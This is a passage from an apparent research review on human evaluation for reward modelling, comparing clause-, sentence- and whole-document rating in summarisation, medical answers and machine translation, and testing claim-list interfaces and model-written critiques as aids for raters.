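The spread between raters rose by 30–40% when they judged half the clauses. Halving the number of judgements increases random error by a factor of √2, or 41%, so the rise is close to what averaging fewer judgements alone would produce. Some of the rise also comes from raters judging different clauses. On PubMed, whole-summary ratings had the smaller spread when raters judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, about five to eight per summary. Clause ratings therefore have the smaller spread only when raters judge enough clauses.

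Sampling can also make raters miss errors, since a rater who judges a random half of a summary has a 50% chance of not seeing its only false clause. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but found it mattered little for the systems they tested, whose summaries contained many errors.

### Highlighting the relevant source sentences

To judge a clause, a rater has to search a source of several thousand words for the passage that supports or contradicts it. Researchers working on short summaries had suggested highlighting the likely passages. Krishna and colleagues compared eight ways of finding them automatically. The best, SuperPAL, ranked the right source sentence in its top three 61% of the time.

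They then planted errors in 50 SQuALITY clauses by swapping names or adding negations, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters judged the clauses with no highlights, SuperPAL's highlights, or highlights the researchers had chosen by hand.

| Highlights | Accuracy | Fleiss's kappa | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 s | 116 s |
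| SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48 s | 85 s |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40 s | 60 s |

Highlights helped raters judge the first few clauses faster but had almost no effect on accuracy. As raters worked through a summary, they got to know the story and could usually find the relevant passage themselves. Five of the raters who judged clauses answered a questionnaire, and nearly all of them said they needed to read the whole source. Highlights helped least when a clause was false, since no passage in the source supported it.

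The planted errors were all local. The researchers had changed the rest of each summary to match the altered clause, so that no contradiction would reveal it. The 93% accuracy therefore shows that suitable raters can detect a false clause with the source in front of them, but the experiment did not test whether they can detect cross-passage errors.

The choice of raters made a much larger difference. On a similar test, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk got 62% right with a kappa of 0.15, while freelancers with professional writing experience got 90% right with a kappa of 0.71. Both groups judged the same unit of text. A developer whose raters disagree might do better to change the raters than to shorten the text.

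### Correctness and relevance in medical answers

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, tested whether *LongEval*'s finding extends beyond faithfulness. They hired six doctors to judge 300 answers to 100 questions from real patients. A physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 each answered every question, and three of the six doctors judged each answer. The doctors judged either the whole answer or up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted within the full answer. The same doctors used both procedures, which avoids one weakness of *LongEval*.

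The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa and scored the sentence ratings both sentence by sentence and combined into one verdict per answer.

| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences, by the two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

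Bologna and colleagues conclude that rating sentence by sentence is suited to factual qualities, and rating whole answers to qualities that depend on context. Relevance depends on context, since a sentence about side effects may be a digression in one answer and the main point of another. Risks are even harder to judge from single sentences, because a rater has to notice that a warning is missing. The doctors reported that sentence ratings were more accurate but harder to give when the context mattered.

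However, the sentence ratings may show high agreement on correctness mainly because the doctors found very little wrong. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, regardless of how often raters use each one. The average correctness rating in the sentence procedure was about 0.97 out of 1. If that means that doctors marked 97% of items correct, two doctors who did so at random would match 94% of the time. Their Randolph's kappa would be about 0.88 with two categories and 0.91 with three, almost the same as the observed figures.

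The same effect lowers measured agreement on sentences for relevance, where the average rating fell from 0.85 for whole answers to 0.72 for sentences. With fewer items in the top category, raters match less often by chance, and this kappa doesn't correct for that. A measure that did might show a smaller contrast between the two qualities.

In Bologna and colleagues' study, rating sentences instead of whole answers changed the ranking, unlike in *LongEval*. The physicians' answers had the lowest correctness rating when judged whole, at 0.78, against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. They had the highest when judged by the sentence, at 0.99, against 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the doctors rating whole answers favoured the models' longer and more elaborate replies, and that judging sentences corrected this bias.

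Another explanation is that the physicians' shorter answers left out something that mattered, which raters could penalise only when they judged whole answers. The two explanations support opposite choices of unit, and the ratings do not distinguish between them. To test which explanation holds, researchers would need an independent list of what each answer should have contained.

### Ratings against preferences

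In *LongEval*, raters gave a score for a summary but a yes or no for a clause, so the form of the question changed along with the unit. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, kept the unit fixed and changed only the question. They took 720 conversations, each with two possible responses, from a public Anthropic preference dataset. Thirty-three students on a graduate computer science course rated individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two responses in each pair, with two raters per item.

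The agreement figures do not support the assumption on which developers usually collect preferences, that people find it easier to compare responses than to score them. When the researchers turned ratings into choices by comparing the two scores, with ties as one of the three possible answers, pairs of raters agreed 54% of the time. They agreed 59% of the time on direct preferences. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.38 for the derived choices and 0.40 for the direct ones.

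The two questions often produced different labels, though. A student who answered both gave matching answers on 60% of pairs, barely more often than two different students matched on the same question. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart. The ambiguous items also differed between the two questions, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

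These results make it harder to attribute all of *LongEval*'s difference to the unit of judgement. In this study, changing the question left overall agreement about the same but changed many individual labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev gave deliberately vague instructions and asked only about "quality", so raters could disagree about what they were judging. More specific instructions might have made the two sets of labels more similar.

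### The same people three days later

Some disagreement between raters arises because the same person doesn't always make the same choice twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this inconsistency for whole-response preferences. For questions from their own ChatGPT history, participants compared two answers, one of which drew on stored personal information. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

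The ten participants preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons and participants it could easily be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so not every mismatch was a reversal.

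A simple model shows how much noise these figures imply. Suppose each person has a stable preference and each choice reflects it with probability q, independently of the other choice. The two choices then match with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If every mismatch was a reversal, a match rate of 68% means that q is 0.80, so roughly one label in five would be a slip. For strong preferences q is about 0.85, and for slight ones about 0.71. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten. That implies a slip on only about one obvious choice in twenty, since half of the random answers are correct by chance.

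The researchers tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. It predicted 72.8% of them, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. A reward model could exceed that rate, because both of the choices it compares contain errors. Under the simple model, a reward model that always predicted each person's stable preference would match about 85% of the strong labels.

The retest covers only whole responses, so it cannot show whether people judge shorter units more consistently the second time. Bologna and colleagues also had each doctor judge six answers again under both procedures, but the sample was too small to settle the question.

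### Whether more agreement makes a better reward model

Some disagreement comes from careless or confused raters, and some from pairs of outputs that are nearly equal in quality. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) asked which pairs make the best training data. They took an existing set of 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and kept the pairs that several people had judged. In one pair, 22 votes went to the same summary, while in another the votes split 11 to 11.

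The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. The first contained the pairs with the highest agreement, the second contained those with the lowest, the third reproduced the full range of agreement in the original data, and the fourth was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other randomly chosen pairs.

The model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. Low-agreement pairs gave poor results because the label on an evenly split pair is close to random. High-agreement pairs are also limited because they tend to contain one obviously worse summary, and a reward model learns little more from such a pair once it scores the two summaries far apart.

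Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries on four qualities, using Kendall's tau.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

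The reward model trained on high-agreement pairs best tracked factual consistency, while the one trained on the full range of pairs did better on coherence and relevance. The medical answers showed a similar pattern, with raters who judged sentences agreeing on correctness but not on relevance. A developer who picks whatever produces the most agreement could end up with a reward model that favors factual accuracy but gives too little weight to coherence.

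Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the full-range set, yet the reward models trained on the two sets scored 0.69 and 0.35 on factual consistency. Something besides agreement must account for much of that difference, perhaps the particular 2,000 pairs used, and it could also account for other differences in the table.

In the last experiment, the researchers used the reward models to train a small summarisation system. They scored its summaries with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. The full-range reward model led to the highest scores and the low-agreement one to the lowest. Although the high-agreement model had predicted human choices well, training with it did not improve two of the three ROUGE measures.

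More agreement is therefore not always better when a developer gets it by discarding hard pairs. Gooding and Mansoor did not test the effect of keeping the same pairs and raising agreement with a better task. Shortening the text that raters judge may help them see a real difference they had overlooked in the full text, or, like discarding hard pairs, it may remove the passages they disagreed about.

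## Rater experiments on error detection: isolated sentences against whole documents

Machine translation researchers have had people judge the same translations as isolated sentences and as whole documents. Unlike agreement figures alone, these experiments can reveal errors that raters miss when they cannot see the surrounding text. Much of the work grew out of a 2018 dispute over whether a machine translation system was as good as human translators.

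### The claim of human parity

In 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English. They had asked bilingual crowd workers to score translations from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time and in random order. Under their definition, a system reaches parity if its scores do not differ significantly from those of human translations. This makes parity easier to reach when the evaluation is worse at detecting differences.

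Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, pointed out three weaknesses in this evaluation. Half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and so easier for a machine to translate. The crowd workers were not professional translators and might have overlooked subtle errors. Because the sentences were shown in random order, nobody could check whether they worked together as an article.

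### The same translations by sentence and by article

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the effect of the missing context. They hired eight professional translators, with about 14 years' experience on average, to compare Microsoft's human and machine translations of news articles by Chinese writers. Each translator compared the two translations of 50 articles of about eight sentences each, and of 104 single sentences, and could call a tie.

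Four of the translators saw the Chinese source and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning (adequacy). The other four saw only the English and chose the better English (fluency). To catch careless raters, the researchers added pairs in which they had scrambled most of one translation. Raters failed to reject the scrambled version in only 6 of 168 cases.

| Question | Text compared | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human | Significance |
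|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | Not significant (p = 0.24) |
| Adequacy | Articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | p < 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | p < 0.01 |
| Fluency | Articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | p < 0.001 |

Here p is the probability of a split at least this uneven if translators had no real preference. On adequacy, translators who saw isolated sentences had no significant preference, much like Microsoft's crowd workers, but those who saw whole articles preferred the human translation.

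The sentence results for each question come from only two translators, because the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone whose sentences overlapped with articles they had read. The article results come from four. This difference could have distorted the comparison, but the two translators whose ratings count in both adequacy results each favoured the human translation more on articles than on sentences. One preferred the machine by 59 to 42 on sentences and by only 26 to 24 on articles. The other split evenly on sentences, at 44 each, and preferred the human by 25 to 10 on articles.

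The shift may also have occurred because an article gives the rater eight times as much evidence as a sentence, so a slight preference on sentences should grow on articles even if no errors span sentences. This is enough to explain the fluency result. Leaving out ties, translators preferred the human version of 62% of sentences. If an article's quality is the sum of its sentences' quality, and the differences between versions are independent and normally distributed, that figure should rise to about 80% for eight-sentence articles, which is more than the 69% observed.

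On adequacy, translators preferred the human version of 46% of sentences. By the same calculation, this should have fallen to about 37% for articles, but it rose to 58%. With so few ratings, the true figure for sentences could be as high as 53%, which would give about 57% for articles. Chance could therefore just about explain the reversal, but it is more likely that translators noticed faults in the articles that they could not see in isolated sentences.

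### Faults that appear only in the article

Läubli and colleagues found faults of this kind in articles where the two procedures had given different results. In one six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater with the Chinese source can reject "Twitter" from a single sentence, but needs the other sentences to see that "WeChat Move", a reasonable name on its own, is inconsistent.

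It is even harder for a fluency rater to spot the error in the name of the Hong Kong festival, which the machine translated as "Ullambana" in one sentence and "Python" in the next. The human translation of the second sentence has "Ullam Cultural Festival", so the rater sees two names side by side. But without the Chinese, the rater can't tell which is right, and "Ullam" may look no more plausible than "Python".

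Sometimes raters can't detect a translation error even with the source sentence. In their 2020 reassessment, Läubli and colleagues give an example from an article about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter. In the machine translation, Zhang spent little time with "his family". The Chinese sentence has no pronoun there, so a bilingual rater who has never heard of Zhang needs the rest of the article to know that "his" is wrong.

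To see how common such errors were, one researcher, bilingual in Chinese and English, classified the errors in 150 sentences without knowing which translation was which. Errors that fitted no other category and were apparent only in a larger context appeared in 12 of the machine's sentences and 6 of the human translator's. That difference could easily be due to chance. Most errors were local, such as wrong words, missing words and bad word order.

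Rare errors can still affect many articles. If 8% of sentences contain a context error and the errors fall at random, about half of all eight-sentence articles contain at least one. At the human translator's rate of 4%, a little over a quarter do.

The ranking experiment had no reference labels. The researchers assumed that the human translation was better and regarded the procedure that detected this as the more sensitive one. The same error count supports their assumption, since 118 of the machine's sentences contained an error, compared with 81 of the human translator's.

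### A second human translation

Läubli and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a new human translation from another agency, which had heavily edited the English. This time, showing raters whole articles did not shift adequacy ratings in favour of the human translation.

| Question | Text compared | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred new human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentences | 34.6% | 18.8% | 46.6% |
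| Adequacy | Articles | 41.0% | 9.0% | 50.0% |
| Fluency | Sentences | 20.7% | 21.2% | 58.2% |
| Fluency | Articles | 18.0% | 21.0% | 61.0% |

Excluding ties, 57% of the adequacy ratings for sentences and 55% of those for articles favoured the human. The researchers report no significant preference in either case. However, the sentence percentages correspond to about 194 ratings for the human and 144 for the machine, a difference that would be significant on the test they used (p < 0.01). Either the percentages or the reported significance must be wrong.

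The pattern probably differed because the new translation's main fault was missing content, which a rater with the source can spot in a single sentence. Its editors had dropped content to make the English smoother, and 62 of its 150 sentences lacked something that was in the Chinese, compared with 34 of the machine translation's. Showing raters whole articles should change the result most when one translation has more errors that span passages than the other, and these two may have differed mainly in other ways.

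In the 2018 WMT campaign, raters scored an English-to-Czech system above the human translation. WMT then gave raters document context and stopped using source texts that were themselves translations. In 2019, the human translation scored significantly higher than the same system. According to Läubli and colleagues, the gap in standardised scores was 11–22% for sentences alone, 24% for sentences with document context and 39% for whole documents. Adding context to sentence ratings made little difference, perhaps because the 2019 raters could not look back at earlier sentences.

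### Raters who can use the context

Toral and colleagues, in their own evaluation of Microsoft's system, had raters judge sentences in their original order, with the previous and next source sentences on the screen. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked the human translation against Microsoft's and Google's. For the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese, both groups ranked the human translation first, but its lead over Microsoft's was significant only among the professionals. The professionals also agreed with each other more closely than the researchers did, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13.

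The study had no isolated-sentence condition, so it does not establish that the neighbouring sentences caused its result. Professionals who saw isolated sentences in the earlier experiment had shown no significant preference on adequacy, but that experiment collected only about 200 adequacy ratings of sentences. In this study professionals compared the human translation with Microsoft's almost 600 times, so it could detect a smaller difference.

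Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, separated the effects of rater expertise and rating method. They re-evaluated English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from WMT 2020. Each text had ten translations, two or three of them by humans. Crowd workers and professional translators both scored each segment (usually a sentence) from 0 to 6, and a separate group of professionals marked every error in each segment. All the raters could consult the rest of the document.

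The error-marking method is a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Raters highlight the words that are wrong and give each error a category and a severity, marking at most five errors per segment. The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse.

The professionals ranked the human translations above all the machine translations, whether they gave scores or marked errors, but the crowd workers did not. One human translation into German came last of ten in the official WMT ratings, and the crowd workers ranked it fifth. Both groups of professionals ranked it third, behind only the other two human translations. The official raters and the crowd workers had document context too, so seeing the document is not enough if raters lack the skill or patience to use it.

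When professionals did the rating, marking errors and scoring segments ranked the systems in almost the same order. For German, only two neighbouring systems changed places. A developer who only wants to know which system is better may gain little from having experts mark errors. The marks are more useful for training a reward model, because they show where each error is and a segment score does not.

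Experts who mark errors are expensive. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that most of its annotators earned the standard commercial rate for translators, while its MQM experts earned twice as much per hour.

### What the full article costs in time

Grundkiewicz and colleagues measured the drawbacks of showing raters context by comparing the WMT screens of 2019, which showed one sentence at a time, with those of 2020, which showed the whole article. Their data cover some 1,200 annotators and about 200,000 sentence scores in each year.

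| Average time | One sentence at a time (2019) | Whole article (2020) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task of 200 sentences | 1 h 6 min | 1 h 51 min | 68% |
| One sentence score | 16 s | 24 s | 47% |
| First three sentences of an article | 52 s | 86 s | 66% |
| Last three sentences of an article | 42 s | 51 s | 20% |
| Article of fewer than 10 sentences | 2 min 2 s | 2 min 48 s | 37% |
| Article of more than 20 sentences | 6 min 54 s | 12 min 1 s | 74% |

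Raters spent most of the extra time at the beginning of an article, which suggests that they read ahead before scoring. Although they could go back, they revised only 1.9% of sentence scores, with at least one change in 9% of documents. If the wider context improved their ratings, it probably did so mainly before they first scored a sentence.

Agreement on whole-document scores rose from a kappa of 0.28 to 0.33, counting scores within 15 points of each other as a match, while agreement on the average of the sentence scores fell from 0.43 to 0.39. Grundkiewicz and colleagues suggest that raters in 2019 may have agreed on high scores because they couldn't see the errors, just as five raters might all pass the sentence about the Python festival.

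A different measure, Krippendorff's alpha, gives a less favourable result. It accounts for how far apart two scores are and how often raters use each part of the scale. For the four languages in both campaigns, alpha fell from 0.34 in 2019 to 0.28 in 2020 for document scores, and from 0.47 to 0.30 for sentence averages. Uniformly high scores would not be enough to explain the better 2019 figures, since alpha corrects for such clustering. The two campaigns also used different articles and systems, and raters agree more easily when translations differ more in quality. The rise in document agreement on the other measure is therefore weak evidence for the 2020 screen.

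### One score per text, or one per sentence

Raters who see a whole text can score it as a whole or sentence by sentence. Castilho (2021), in *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, tested both methods with professional translators. In the first phase, five translators judged either random sentences or whole texts. In the second, eight translators scored either random sentences or each sentence of a text that they could see in full.

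In the first phase, translators had to say whether each text contained an error. In one of the two sets they agreed perfectly, because they found at least one error in every text. Such a coarse label on a long text can therefore produce full agreement without helping to tell a good translation from a bad one.

In the second phase, agreement was usually somewhat higher for isolated sentences, as measured by Fleiss's kappa.

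| Texts | Context shown | Adequacy | Fluency | Choice of better translation | Whether there is an error | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | Sentence only | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Set 1 | Full text | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Set 2 | Sentence only | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Set 2 | Full text | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Castilho concludes that when raters see the whole text, they agree more if they score each sentence than if they score the text as a whole. The differences between isolated sentences and sentences in context were smaller than those in the first phase, where agreement on whole texts in one set was below chance.

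Other experiments do not show the same advantage for isolated sentences. In the 2018 comparison of human and machine translation by Läubli and colleagues, agreement between raters (kappa) on fluency was 0.13 for sentences and 0.32 for articles, while agreement on adequacy was 0.14 for sentences and 0.13 for articles. The translators who served as raters made one choice per article between two versions, while Castilho's also gave scores and marked errors. It is hard to draw a general rule about agreement from such small groups of raters.

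The first group of translators, who had to judge each text as a whole, reported that this was more tiring than judging single sentences. On a scale from 1 (very tiring) to 6 (not tiring at all), they gave whole texts 1.8 and single sentences 3.2. They also found errors harder to spot in full texts. The second group found isolated sentences more tiring than sentences within a full text, rating them 3.75 and 4.62. They also found errors easier to spot with the full text available, rating this 5.12 out of 6 against 4.5 for isolated sentences.

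The texts in the second phase were short, which may have made the task more pleasant. Still, the results suggest that translators found summing up a whole text more tiring than having it in front of them.

### A small unit with the whole text in view

Taken together, the translation studies favour showing raters the complete output and its source while having them apply each label to a sentence or a marked span. *LongEval* had raters judge clauses in the same way. This approach avoids the additivity problem that arises when raters score sentences in isolation.

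Freitag and colleagues instructed their raters to go through the segments in order and allowed them to return to earlier ones. They were told to mark a phrase as an error if it was wrong in the document, even if it would be acceptable elsewhere, and to accept a phrase that looked doubtful alone but was fine in the document. Context therefore prevents false alarms as well as missed errors. Castilho (2021), in *Towards document-level human MT evaluation*, uses the term "misevaluation" for the mistakes raters can make when they judge sentences out of context.

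Having raters read a whole document to judge its sentences is efficient only if they label a good part of it. If the developer samples one sentence from an eight-sentence article, the rater spends less time judging but still has to read the whole article. It therefore makes more sense to sample whole documents, or several sentences from the same document, than single sentences from many.

Raters also have to decide where to mark an error that spans two passages. In the festival example, the second name is plainly the mistake. But when a translation uses "WeChat mobile" in one sentence and "WeChat Move" in another, a rater could mark the first, the second or both. Each choice records the same inconsistency, but it would change which text a reward model trained on separate sentences learns to penalise. Developers need a rule for such cases, or a label that can link two passages.

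The reward model also needs to be trained with the same wide context the rater had. Suppose a rater marks "WeChat Move" as wrong because an earlier sentence used another name. A reward model given only the marked sentence can't learn the reason, and may learn to penalize the name itself.

### What a source text settles

In translation, the source text determines most of what a correct output must say. Someone judging an essay or a piece of advice has no such standard and may have to check claims against the outside world. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) tested how raters judge translations when they can see the context but not the source.

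Four professional translators who worked for eBay rated Portuguese translations of travel reviews and customer support pages and marked the errors in them. They judged each sentence with the full translation in view, first without the English source and a week later with it. In the 41 sentences that tested a single system, they marked an average of 24 errors without the source and 29 with it. They also compared two systems on other texts. In the weaker system's translations, they marked 43 errors per rater both with and without the source. In the stronger system's, they marked 15 without it and 13 with it.

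Some of these errors were visible from context, even without the source text. In a review of the Great Wall of China, the machine used three Portuguese words for "wall", including one that refers to the interior walls of a building. Each word is correct in some texts, but a reader of the whole review can see that they can't all describe the same monument.

The researchers then judged that 325 of the 333 errors raters had reported, or 98%, were detectable without the source. They knew what the errors were when they sorted them, so this doesn't mean that raters without a source will find 98% of errors. The exceptions included a translation that called a steep mountain ridge "incredible" and one that omitted an entire sentence explaining that customers need an account to bid in an auction, though both read well in Portuguese.

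Without the source, one translator marked 6 errors in the 41 sentences and another marked 46. Raters can differ greatly in strictness even when average counts are similar, and a reward model trained on the first translator's labels would learn a much more lenient standard than one trained on the second's.

Omissions are harder to detect in open-ended text than in translation. A translator with the source can see that a sentence is missing, because every source sentence should have a counterpart in the translation. A rater of open-ended text has no source to check against, so even with the whole text, they will notice a missing warning only if they already know it should be there.

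Most of these experiments also used short documents. An eight-sentence article fits on a screen, and a rater who reaches the end can still remember the beginning. In the WMT data, when raters saw whole articles, agreement fell as the articles grew longer, and articles of more than 20 sentences took 12 minutes on average. A 10,000-word report contains several hundred sentences. At 24 seconds per sentence, scoring 400 of them would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the rater might still miss that a figure on page 30 contradicts one on page 2.

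## Rater experiments on task design: claim lists, critiques, instructions and time

If scoring a long document sentence by sentence is too slow, raters can still give one verdict on the whole document. A developer can try to make that verdict more accurate by rearranging the text on the screen, pointing out possible faults, or asking raters a different question.

### Two responses as two lists of claims

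Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tested a screen that breaks two responses into short claims. The rater still picks one response, so the developer gets an ordinary preference label. The screen works in four steps:

1. Software divides each response into sentences, and GPT-4 divides each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each. Its prompt asks it to keep to the original wording. If a sentence mentions that an actor "has written and directed two short films", the writing and the directing become separate claims.
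2. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation, and the screen shows less relevant claims in paler grey. The claims stay in their original order unless the rater sorts them by relevance.
3. The software links claims with similar meanings across the two lists, and GPT-4 supplies a keyword for each link. When the rater points at a claim, the screen highlights the linked claim and the original sentence.
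4. The full responses stay on the screen beside the lists, and the rater can fold the lists away and read only the text.

Nobody scores the claims one by one, so the approach doesn't assume that the quality of a response is the sum of the quality of its claims. A rater can still prefer the response with fewer good claims because it is more coherent.

### Simulated raters

Shi and colleagues first tried the idea on simulated raters, using 50 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preferences. A language model scored the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 1, either as a whole or claim by claim. They then multiplied the difference between the two scores by a consistency factor from 0 to 10 and put the result into the logistic formula. With a factor of 0, the simulated rater chooses at random, and with a factor of 10, it nearly always picks the response with the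 higher score.

Below a factor of 2, all the claim-based methods matched the human labels more often than whole-response scoring did. The benefit levelled off above a factor of 3. At every level, the best method ignored low-relevance claims and gave extra weight to linked claims.

The advantage of claim-based scoring in the simulation may show only that sums are larger than averages. The paper describes the claim-based score as an average, but its formulas add the claim scores without dividing. Suppose two responses have 15 claims each, with a mean helpfulness of 0.7 in one and 0.6 in the other. When the factor for rater consistency is 1, a rater who compares the means picks the better response 52% of the time, and a rater who compares the sums picks it 82% of the time. Adding the scores therefore makes an inconsistent rater look much more accurate, even if claims are no easier to judge than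 paragraphs. This advantage shrinks as raters become more consistent, as it does in the simulation.

### Ten pairs and 160 people

For the main study, Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each rater made five comparisons with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side screen. The raters' choices matched the HH-RLHF label 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.03). Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

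Whether a gain of 4.7 percentage points justifies an extra 18 seconds depends on how much information each label carries. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, a label carries about 0.039 bits when 61.6% of labels are right and about 0.078 bits when 66.3% are. DxHF would therefore double the information per label, and would yield more information per hour of rating if a comparison on the plain screen takes more than about 18 seconds. It probably does, because raters have to read two responses of at least five sentences each.

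However, the raters might have done just as well on the plain screen if they had spent another 18 seconds on it. The study had no condition that slowed raters down without showing claims, so we can't separate the benefit of the lists from the benefit of taking longer.

The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among the 138 participants who remained after the researchers excluded those who rated their certainty 5 out of 5. If the researchers removed whole participants, as their wording suggests, the averages imply that the other 22 did about six points worse with DxHF. That would fit some participants' comments that the extra information was distracting in simple comparisons. But those 22 people gave only about 110 answers on each screen. The researchers also measured certainty during the task, so the screen may have affected who counted as uncertain.

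A greater concern is that accuracy here means agreement with crowd preferences, so a rater who disagrees with the crowd counts as wrong even if the crowd overlooked an error. Pairs of students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study agreed on only 59% of similar comparisons, so the 61.6% accuracy with the plain screen may reflect ordinary differences of opinion more than careless reading. DxHF moved raters closer to the consensus, which is useful if the consensus is right.

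The study also had only ten pairs, so a rise of 47 points on one pair would produce the whole average effect. The researchers had removed pairs that differed in length by more than 30 words and questions that called for specialist knowledge. Raters finished 95% of comparisons within 200 seconds, which is enough time to read about 830 words at 250 words a minute. The results therefore apply to short answers of similar length to everyday questions, and do not show whether claim lists help with long reports.

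### Links, shading and the text as a whole

In a smaller study, 36 other people each made three comparisons with the full interface, three without the links and three without the shading by relevance, giving 108 answers per version.

| Version | Mean usefulness rating | Accuracy | Implied correct answers out of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 4.31 | 66.7% | 72 |
| Without links | 3.94 | 65.7% | 71 |
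| Without relevance shading | 3.81 | 63.0% | 68 |

Usefulness ratings differed significantly, but raters gave only one more correct answer with the full version than with the version without links. So the study shows that people liked both features, but not that either one improves their labels. It also had no version that showed only the original text.

Shi and colleagues write that the design does not suit judgements of coherence, tone or style. One participant warned of missing the overall impression by not reading "the text as a whole". The full text is on the screen, but raters may stop reading it once they have a shorter list. Raters would be more tempted to do this with longer outputs, because the lists would save more reading.

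The lists could also introduce bias. If the relevance model shades out a warning because the user didn't ask about safety, many raters may overlook it.

### Model-written critiques

DxHF reorganises a response but adds no comments to it. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) compares it with five other rating screens and suggests that language models could also mark possible problems for the rater, an idea OpenAI tested in 2022.

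In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. Each summary answered a question about a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, such as what a story's setting was. Raters had to list every flaw they could find. Half worked alone, and the other half saw eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

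Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. Raters found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged 71% of the other critiques from assisted raters to be valid, and 73% of those from unassisted raters.

Assisted raters made more criticisms overall. Their valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and by my calculation their invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, an increase of about 70%, though the invalid share barely changed. This increase matters for a reward model that learns from the raters' criticisms.

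In an earlier test, the researchers varied the number of critiques on the screen:

| Model critiques shown | Average time | Flaws that raters reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 min | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 min | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 min | 1.31 |

Raters therefore reported more flaws in about the same time. Adding supporting quotations from the passage saved a little under a minute but didn't help them report more flaws. Highlighting the words that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time. Source highlighting had a similarly modest effect in *LongEval*.

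These results concern lists of flaws, but most reward models learn from comparisons. Saunders and colleagues had started with comparisons, using the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the reference. Critiques written by people made single raters significantly more accurate, while the model's critiques brought only small gains that could have been due to chance. They dropped the experiment because it took too much labelling.

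One possible reason is that a critique can lower a rater's opinion of both outputs. When raters scored the model's own summaries from 1 to 7, critiques reduced the average score from 5.6 to 4.9. If both outputs lose the same amount, the preference between them doesn't change.

### Critiques of code

OpenAI tried the method again with a stronger model and harder material in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to review code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT quotes part of the answer and attaches a comment, much like a span label with an explanation.

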